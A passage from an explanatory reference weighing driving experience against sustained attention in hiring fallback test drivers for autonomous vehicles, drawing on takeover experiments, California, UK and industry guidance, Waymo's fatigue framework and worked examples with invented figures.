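The experienced drivers were the slowest to respond to the command, and they took 2.65 seconds longer than the unlicensed group to complete the whole task. He et al. attribute this to steering-wheel habits. The experienced drivers also felt much less accustomed to the joystick than the unlicensed group did, with average ratings of 9.7 and 3.6 on a scale where 10 was the worst score.

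But habit doesn't explain the whole pattern. Newly licensed drivers had had much less time to form habits, yet they took the longest to complete the whole task. He and colleagues suggest that they lacked confidence and deliberated more. Most of the extra time came after the first response, while people were stopping the van and changing gear. In an emergency, the 0.7 seconds that the experienced drivers lost in responding would matter more than a slow gear change afterwards.

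The experienced drivers stopped about 1.4 metres further from the barrier than people without a licence, roughly half a second's travel at the van's top speed, but the overall difference between the groups fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.064). The experienced drivers may have judged the danger sooner or preferred a wider margin.

The experiment's results may not apply to test vehicles with ordinary controls, where a driver's habits should help her. But they suggest that experience with a steering wheel doesn't automatically transfer to different controls. The experienced group was also young, averaging 23 years old, and someone who has driven for 20 years might have more trouble adapting.

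### What driving assessors attend to

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight people who train driving examiners in the Netherlands and who each drove more than 20,000 kilometres a year. They sat behind a partition in the back of a car, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden driver in front drove. When the car met a real traffic jam and slowed to 60 kilometres an hour or less, they could press two buttons to switch on an automated lane-keeping system, which the researchers had told them was simulated.

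The instructions allowed the drivers to take their eyes off the road while the system was on. They had to take over when a screen turned orange or red and a sound played, or when they needed to leave the motorway, and they could take over at any other time. Throughout the drive, they said aloud what they were noticing and thinking.

The assessors generally kept watching anyway. They assessed the surrounding traffic as soon as they had to take over, tried to understand why things were happening, and saw a need to step in early to keep traffic flowing. They also stayed physically ready to take control and tracked whether the automation was on. This resembles the work of a fallback test driver more than most takeover experiments do, because the assessors were looking for reasons to intervene instead of waiting for a request.

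However, the study does not show that expertise made the assessors attentive. It had no ordinary drivers for comparison, and each assessor had to describe the road aloud with an experimenter sitting beside them, which would have made it hard to daydream. Bazilinskyy and colleagues limit their conclusion to short periods of use. They also used a large language model to sort the transcripts into themes, which show what the assessors talked about but don't measure how many problems they missed.

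The study also can't show how well the assessors would have controlled the car, since their steering wheel wasn't connected to it. It does describe good supervision by people who judge driving for a living, and that description could be useful for designing training.

### One training session and years of driving

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether training could improve takeovers in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. The 48 participants had held a licence for no more than a year and had driven less than 5,000 kilometres in that time. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 16.

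The basic group learned only how to use the system. The classroom group also discussed crashes involving automation and learned about the system's limits and the driver's legal responsibilities. The practice group had the same lessons and then rehearsed takeovers four times, with immediate feedback on their speed and accuracy.

Everyone then took over driving four times in a simulator while doing arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. Six or 10 seconds before they reached roadworks or thick fog, a voice told them to take over. The classroom and practice groups both responded about 0.8 seconds faster than the basic group. At the road's speed limit of 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 27 metres in that time. Practice did not make responses any faster than classroom training did, but it seemed to improve steering, as the practice group stayed 0.11 metres closer to the centre of the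 lane than the basic group.

This one training session compares well with years of driving for response speed. Dai and colleagues did not attribute faster takeovers to experience, and in He's study, experienced drivers responded more slowly than people who had never held a licence. Both training and experience improved steering, but Dai's summary includes no figure for the benefit of experience, so it can't be compared with the 0.11 metres for training.

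The comparison is rough because the experiments used different vehicles, warnings and hazards. Experienced drivers were also 2.3 seconds faster in the brain-scanner study, nearly three times the effect of Wang and colleagues' training, but the scanner study measured how quickly people recognised a hazard on film. A fair comparison would put trained new drivers and untrained experienced drivers through the same takeovers. Training might also help experienced drivers less, since they may already do some of what it teaches.

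Part of the benefit came from what drivers did before the warning. The practice group spent 23 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the basic group, and 13 points more looking at the road ahead. They also completed fewer arithmetic problems. Training may therefore improve both attention and response, which years of driving have not clearly been shown to do. But these drivers had just heard about crashes and their own legal liability, and the experiment did not test whether they would still watch the road weeks later or at the end of a long shift.

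### When there is no warning

A takeover request largely removes the need for drivers to notice a hazard themselves. In Pipkorn's garbage-bag experiments, the only drivers who crashed had received no request. But Jarosch and colleagues found in 2019 that several people failed to respond to a request at all after a long automated drive in a simulator.

The main results differ in how much the driver had to notice for herself.

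| Study | Was there a warning? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Yes, but it did not show where the hazard was | Experienced drivers regained awareness sooner |
| Dai and colleagues | Level 3 takeovers, which normally follow a request | Experienced drivers steered more steadily |
| Lotz and colleagues | Level 3 takeovers, which normally follow a request | Truck drivers responded quickly, with no comparison group |
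| He and colleagues, command | Yes | Experienced drivers were slower with a joystick |
| He and colleagues, barrier | No | No reliable difference |
| Bazilinskyy and colleagues | Sometimes | Assessors kept watching, with no comparison group |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, 6 or 10 seconds ahead | Trained drivers responded faster |

Experiments with a warning probably overstate how much experience would help without one. In the invented example from the start of this reference, the newcomer had a 90% chance of recognising a hazard in time and a 90% chance of responding adequately, while his experienced colleague had a 98% chance of each. If a warning guarantees that both are attending, the newcomer prevents 81% of crashes and his colleague prevents 96%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Without a warning, if each has only a 70% chance of attending, the gap shrinks to about 10 points because she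 has fewer chances to use her skill.

In these takeover studies, the barrier was the only unannounced event on which researchers compared people with different amounts of experience. It was a poor test of noticing because the van was moving at little more than walking pace towards a large red object, only minutes into the ride. The 2021 simulator study of drivers supervising a car's speed and steering is more encouraging, because its experienced drivers anticipated conflicts without being told to take over. But those conflicts developed in the surrounding traffic, where ordinary driving experience is most useful. A steering fault, or an obstacle the car fails to detect, may not give a driver the clues that traffic does.

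None of these experiments compared new and experienced drivers on a silent failure after a long, uneventful drive. Some excluded the behaviour that such a test would need to measure. Liang and colleagues, for example, discarded 16 takeovers in which drivers either took control before the request or forgot to press a button. That was reasonable in a study of responses to requests, but a fallback test driver often has to act before any warning.

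## Should companies hire experienced drivers to supervise autonomous vehicles?

Companies have good reasons to prefer experienced drivers, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting them to stay attentive for longer than new drivers. An experienced driver will probably recognise more hazards and steer more steadily once she takes over, but these skills help only if she is watching the road when something goes wrong. A company therefore has to decide how to weigh years of driving against evidence that a person keeps watching.

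### What a test driver needs to qualify

California has some of the most detailed rules. The state approved the current version on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and others were due to follow over the next few months (TTNews, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

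The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver to have held a valid licence for the past three years, to have no more than one violation point on her record, and not to have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years disqualifies her. These conditions don't guarantee much practice, because a person can hold a licence for three years and hardly drive.

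The manufacturer must also train the driver. The training must include time behind the wheel with someone who knows the system's capabilities and limits, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the driver's experience with that type of system to the system's technical maturity. The rules call the instructor an "experienced driver" and define this partly by skill with the manufacturer's own technology, so years on the road alone are not enough to qualify.

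Test drivers in California must be aware of the situation or actively monitoring the vehicle, and able to take control immediately. But the sections on their qualifications and training include no test of whether they can do this for a whole shift. Manufacturers that use remote drivers must describe how they will assess and reduce fatigue. The same sections contain no similar requirement for test drivers sitting in the car, although drivers of heavy trucks must obey limits on their working hours.

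California now allows companies to test heavy autonomous trucks but requires the test driver to hold the proper class of licence for the vehicle. Companies testing the largest trucks there will therefore need qualified truck drivers, whether or not their experience helps them monitor.

British law requires trials of autonomous vehicles to have a driver, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The 2023 edition of the UK government's *Code of Practice* strongly recommends that this driver have several years' experience with the relevant category of vehicle. It also says companies should set up a process for monitoring drivers' awareness and distraction, and consider how to measure their performance. Details of the 2023 edition may no longer apply, because the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in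 public* (2019) lists a revision on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements". A separate document, the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), covers vehicles without a safety driver.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, offers more detailed voluntary guidance on selection. It recommends at least three years' driving experience, a basic driving test, drug screening and a criminal background check (AVSC, 2019). It also recommends using interviews and questionnaires to establish whether candidates have a "safety mindset", which includes interest in new technology without naive confidence in it.

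| | California DMV | UK government, 2023 edition | AVSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Proper class, with a valid licence for three years | Appropriate category | Valid for the class of vehicle |
| Driving record | Limits on violations, crashes and drink- or drug-driving | No history suggesting a risk to the public | No serious moving violations in three years |
| Driving experience | No separate minimum | Several years "strongly recommended" | At least three years |
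| Training on the system | Required | Expected | Classroom, closed course and supervised road driving |
| Test of sustained attention before hiring | None | None | None |

The interviews are a weak substitute for the missing test, because the Army aviators' ratings of their trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. A candidate who says in an interview that she expects the system to fail may still stop checking it after a month without a failure.

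AVSC recommends that trainers test drivers' responses at frequent, random intervals and teach drivers to notice when their attention has drifted. Training should also include fault injection, in which an instructor makes the system fail on a closed course so that the driver has to intervene. This gives drivers practice with the failures they will be watching for, which they don't get from ordinary driving.

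AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated operation as a baseline, adjusted for the road environment, the system's maturity and how rested the driver is. Two hours is long, given how far hazard detection fell within 40 minutes in Greenlee's simulator study. Drivers should also feel free to stop whenever they need to, but that relies on them noticing their own lapses.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a guide to road testing called J3018. In the rationale for the 2019 edition, it advised companies to pair novice testers with more experienced ones so that the novices could learn how to react in various situations (SAE International, 2019). It then revised the guide to incorporate the AVSC guidance (SAE International, 2020). *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers* (Gardner Business Media) reports that SAE recommends that drivers of early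 prototypes learn emergency handling and evasive driving, and that vehicles carry two people who can help keep each other attentive.

Since July 2026, employers have also been able to look for a formal qualification. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out skill examinations that certified examiners give to test drivers. The results should be a better guide to a person's relevant skills than years of driving, but the document's published scope doesn't mention sustained attention.

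### What happened when people did the job

Some of the earliest evidence comes from people with no special qualifications. In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who had not helped to develop its automated driving system use it on freeways. They had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022) report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that some participants used their phones extensively or took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and some slept. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point during the programme.

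Incautious behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and in 66% of those longer than 30 minutes. Some increase would be expected even if behaviour didn't worsen with time, because a longer session has more minutes in which something can go wrong. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45, and people were equally likely to misbehave in every minute, a rate of 11% in short sessions would imply about 41% in long ones. The actual figure of 66% suggests that behaviour also worsened with time, though this depends on the actual session lengths.

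Much of this behaviour was deliberate, so it is better evidence of complacency than of a vigilance decrement. It also appeared within two weeks of regular use, so a hiring test that lasts an afternoon could easily miss it.

A test driver's other skills matter little once she looks away from the road. In the best-known case, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the test driver had failed to monitor the road because her phone was distracting her. She had supervised the car on the same route many times, but she looked back at the road only about a second before the impact, when even an excellent driver could have done very little.

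The Board also criticised Uber's oversight of its test drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Several months before the crash, Uber had switched from two people in each car to one. A single crash can't show whether a more experienced driver would have kept watching the road, or whether knowing the route made this driver less careful.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now has a much more elaborate training system for its test drivers, whom it calls autonomous specialists. They take classroom lessons, practise on closed courses and learn defensive driving. Transportation companies that work with Waymo employ them, so the company that develops the technology may not choose who supervises it.

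Favaro and colleagues describe a framework with 20 countermeasures against fatigue, including education, automated and human monitoring of drowsiness, flexible breaks, and in-car activities to keep drivers engaged. When drivers begin or resume supervising, they rate their sleepiness on the nine-point scale that Anund's team used in Sweden. Drivers who rate themselves 6 or higher should consider an extra break, after which they rate themselves again.

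Experience could make these ratings less useful. If professional drivers get used to feeling sleepy, as Anund's young professionals may have, companies that hire them should put less trust in how alert they say they are.

Pride may cause the same problem. In listening sessions, Waymo's drivers said they were proud of not showing fatigue in front of a colleague and reluctant to report colleagues they were close to. They also tended to time their extra breaks to suit the other person. Some assumed everything was fine until the second driver said otherwise. But the second driver sits to one side, without a clear view of the first driver's face, and may be busy with other work or become drowsy too.

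These problems with relying on a second person to detect fatigue cast doubt on whether an experienced colleague in the next seat will keep a newcomer alert, though they don't show that two people miss as many road hazards as one. The colleague may be more useful for teaching the newcomer what a dangerous situation looks like.

Under Waymo's framework, new drivers start in two-person crews and are assessed before they supervise alone. Employers should reassess anyone who has frequent or severe episodes of fatigue. This is a form of selection on measured performance, but it measures fatigue, and a driver who is wide awake can still miss a failure. There seem to be no public figures on how many failures Waymo's test drivers miss, or on whether the former professional drivers among them miss fewer.

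### The value of experience in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much experience could be worth. At the start of a watch, an ordinary driver has a 95% chance of attending, an 80% chance of recognising a hazard in time and a 90% chance of responding adequately. Multiplying these, as before, gives his chance of preventing a crash:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68

An experienced driver is equally likely to be attending but is better at the other two steps:

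0.95 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.83

After an uneventful hour, each driver's chance of paying attention has dropped to 75%. The ordinary driver now prevents 54% of crashes and the experienced driver 66%, which for each is 21% fewer crashes than at the start. The experienced driver is still clearly the better choice, but she now prevents slightly fewer crashes than the ordinary driver did at the start.

The table lists other possibilities. In two of them, experience changes how fast attention declines. In the last two, the company has chosen people because they are steady monitors.

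| Driver | Chance of attending, start to late | Crashes prevented at the start | Crashes prevented late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% to 75% | 68% | 54% |
| Experienced, same decline | 95% to 75% | 83% | 66% |
| Experienced, slower decline | 95% to 85% | 83% | 74% |
| Experienced, faster decline | 95% to 65% | 83% | 57% |
| Ordinary, steady monitor | 95% to 90% | 68% | 65% |
| Experienced, steady monitor | 95% to 90% | 83% | 79% |

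If experience halves the decline in attention, the experienced driver prevents 74% of crashes late in the watch, more than the ordinary driver prevents at any point. If experience makes attention decline faster, perhaps because she has learned that nothing usually happens, she still prevents slightly more crashes than the ordinary driver. With these figures, the ordinary driver is the better choice only if the experienced driver's chance of paying attention falls below about 62%. So a company can have good reason to hire experienced drivers even if it doesn't believe that experience slows the decrement.

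However, inattention reduces the experienced driver's success rate more than the ordinary driver's. She fails to prevent 17% of crashes at the start of the watch and 34% late in it, while his failures rise from 32% to 46%. If a break raised the chance that a driver is paying attention back to 95%, it would prevent another 17 crashes in every 100 hazards for her and another 14 for him. A company that hires skilled drivers and then cuts their breaks therefore loses part of the benefit of their skill.

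The experienced driver's advantage depends heavily on recognising an automated vehicle's failures, which ordinary driving may not teach. If she recognised only 80% of these failures in time, the same as the ordinary driver, but kept her advantage in responding, she would lose most of her overall advantage. Late in the watch, she would prevent 57% of crashes and he would prevent 54%.

### Should a company hire on experience?

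Companies have fairly strong reasons to hire experienced drivers, who are better at recognising hazards and steering. Licences and driving records are also easy to check, whereas somebody has to design a proper monitoring test and each applicant needs hours to take it.

Experienced drivers' skills are probably most useful in early testing, when a prototype often needs help and its driver must frequently recognise hazards and take over. These interventions also break up the monitoring. Waymo's testing missions can include ordinary manual driving too, where an experienced driver's habits are directly useful.

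Companies still have good reasons not to rely on experience. Years of service did not predict how many targets camera operators detected, and years of driving might be a similarly poor predictor of how well a person monitors. Experience could even be a disadvantage in a test vehicle with unusual controls, like the joystick in He's experiment.

"Experience" can mean different things. A driver might have spent ten years delivering parcels, six months supervising the same automated system, or two days catching deliberate faults on a test track. Only the test track would have given her much practice at detecting failures, so an employer should ask applicants how many failures they have had to catch and how they caught them.

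Fault training might also make up for a shortage of driving experience. In Wang's simulator, one session improved new drivers' takeovers and led them to spend more time looking at the road. A company could train a promising newcomer in a few weeks instead of waiting years for him to gain experience. It is unclear whether such training would help newcomers recognise ordinary hazards as well as experienced drivers do.

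A very strict experience requirement shrinks the pool of applicants, which could make it harder for the company to choose people who monitor well. With the invented figures above, an ordinary driver who monitors steadily prevents 65% of crashes late in the watch, and an experienced driver with the usual decline prevents 66%. A company that rejected the steady monitor for having two years' experience instead of three might gain almost nothing. But if he were a complete beginner, he would prevent fewer crashes from the start, which would put people at risk in the first half-hour.

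### Selecting people who keep watching

A company could instead have applicants supervise a simulated vehicle for two hours, with nothing going wrong until a few failures that trigger no alarm near the end. The company would then know how well each person monitors late in a watch, whatever the reason. Late performance is a better basis for hiring than the size of the decline, because an applicant who starts very high and declines a little could still be a better choice than one who stays mediocre throughout.

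A driver's late detection rate is also much easier to measure than her decline. If she really detects 80% of late events, a test with 100 of them would estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points either way. Measuring her decline would also require early events, and 100 of each would give a margin of about 11 points, which is larger than the average decline in Teichner's pooled experiments. Reducing the margin to about 5.5 points would take 400 early events and 400 late ones.

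Even 100 late events are too many for one session, because frequent failures would keep people alert. The company would have to spread them over many sessions, which is impractical for applicants. A short test could still reject people who miss several obvious failures, but it couldn't reliably rank those who pass, because some of the highest scorers would have been lucky.

Companies may therefore do better to use the test as a rough filter and keep measuring people after hiring them. Airports do something similar by testing screeners with fictional threats, and they need about 100 of these threats to get a reasonably reliable score for each screener.

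AVSC advises companies never to inject faults on public roads, since a driver who misses one could kill somebody. A safer test would ask drivers to press a button on the steering wheel when they see harmless things, such as temporary road signs, and then compare their reports with the vehicle's camera footage. With eight signs in each two-hour stint, a driver would reach 100 after about 13 stints. This would measure whether she is looking at the road, but not whether she would recognise that the vehicle had failed to detect a pedestrian. The extra task could also make her more attentive or distract her. To test recognition, companies would need to inject occasional unannounced faults on a closed course after a long, dull drive.

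Driver-monitoring cameras can show where a driver is looking, but she can look straight at a hazard and still wait for the car to avoid it, as some drivers in Pipkorn's study may have done.

No published study seems to show that test drivers chosen for how well they monitor in a test prevent more crashes than those chosen for their driving experience. Applicants will also try hard on a test that decides whether they get the job, and may behave differently after months of uneventful work. The Google employees knew about the cameras and still became inattentive. Repeated checks at work would partly address this problem if drivers can't predict them.

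### When the vehicle hardly ever needs help

As automated systems improve, monitoring becomes a larger part of the problem. AVSC warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. Rare failures are also easier to miss, which is known as the prevalence effect, and a driver who has seen none for months has more reason to trust the system.

Driving skill prevents fewer crashes when drivers are less likely to be paying attention. In the example above, the experienced driver prevents 15 more crashes per 100 hazards than the ordinary driver when both have a 95% chance of attending, 12 more at 75%, and 8 more at 50%. But raising the ordinary driver's chance of attending by 15 points prevents about 11 more crashes per 100 hazards, whether he starts from 50% or 75%. A company testing a mature system should therefore give more weight to monitoring, relative to driving skill,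 than one testing an early prototype.

Testing can still become safer overall as automation improves, even if the driver becomes a worse safeguard. Suppose an early prototype needs a driver to prevent a crash once every 100 hours, and she succeeds 68% of the time. Over 10,000 hours, that leaves 32 crashes. If a later version needs her only once in 10,000 hours and she succeeds 54% of the time, the expected number falls to 0.46. Other road users are far safer because the vehicle needs her so much less often. Hiring a better driver would also prevent fewer additional crashes over the same number of hours, although it could still be worthwhile for a large fleet.

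Existing guidance doesn't fully reflect this change. AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early-stage testing, and SAE recommends some of the most demanding driver training only for early prototypes. That makes sense for handling skills, because early prototypes behave less predictably. But Favaro and colleagues caution against applying the same reasoning to fatigue and complacency, since the driver of a late-stage prototype has less to do. AVSC partly recognises the problem by suggesting that driver monitoring may become more important as the technology matures.

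Testing autonomous vehicles can require thousands of hours of supervision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company's vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Under California's new rules, a company must test heavy trucks for 500,000 autonomous miles with a driver before it can apply to test them without one. At an average of 50 miles an hour, that is 10,000 hours of supervision.

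Rare failures also make it harder to identify good monitors. If a truck needed help once every 1,000 hours, those 10,000 hours would include only about ten real tests of all the drivers combined. A driver could work for a year without an incident because she was an excellent monitor, or because nothing happened while she was looking away. A company with a mature system would need artificial checks to tell the difference. It could assign its most skilled drivers to new software and unfamiliar roads, where they are more likely to have to take over.
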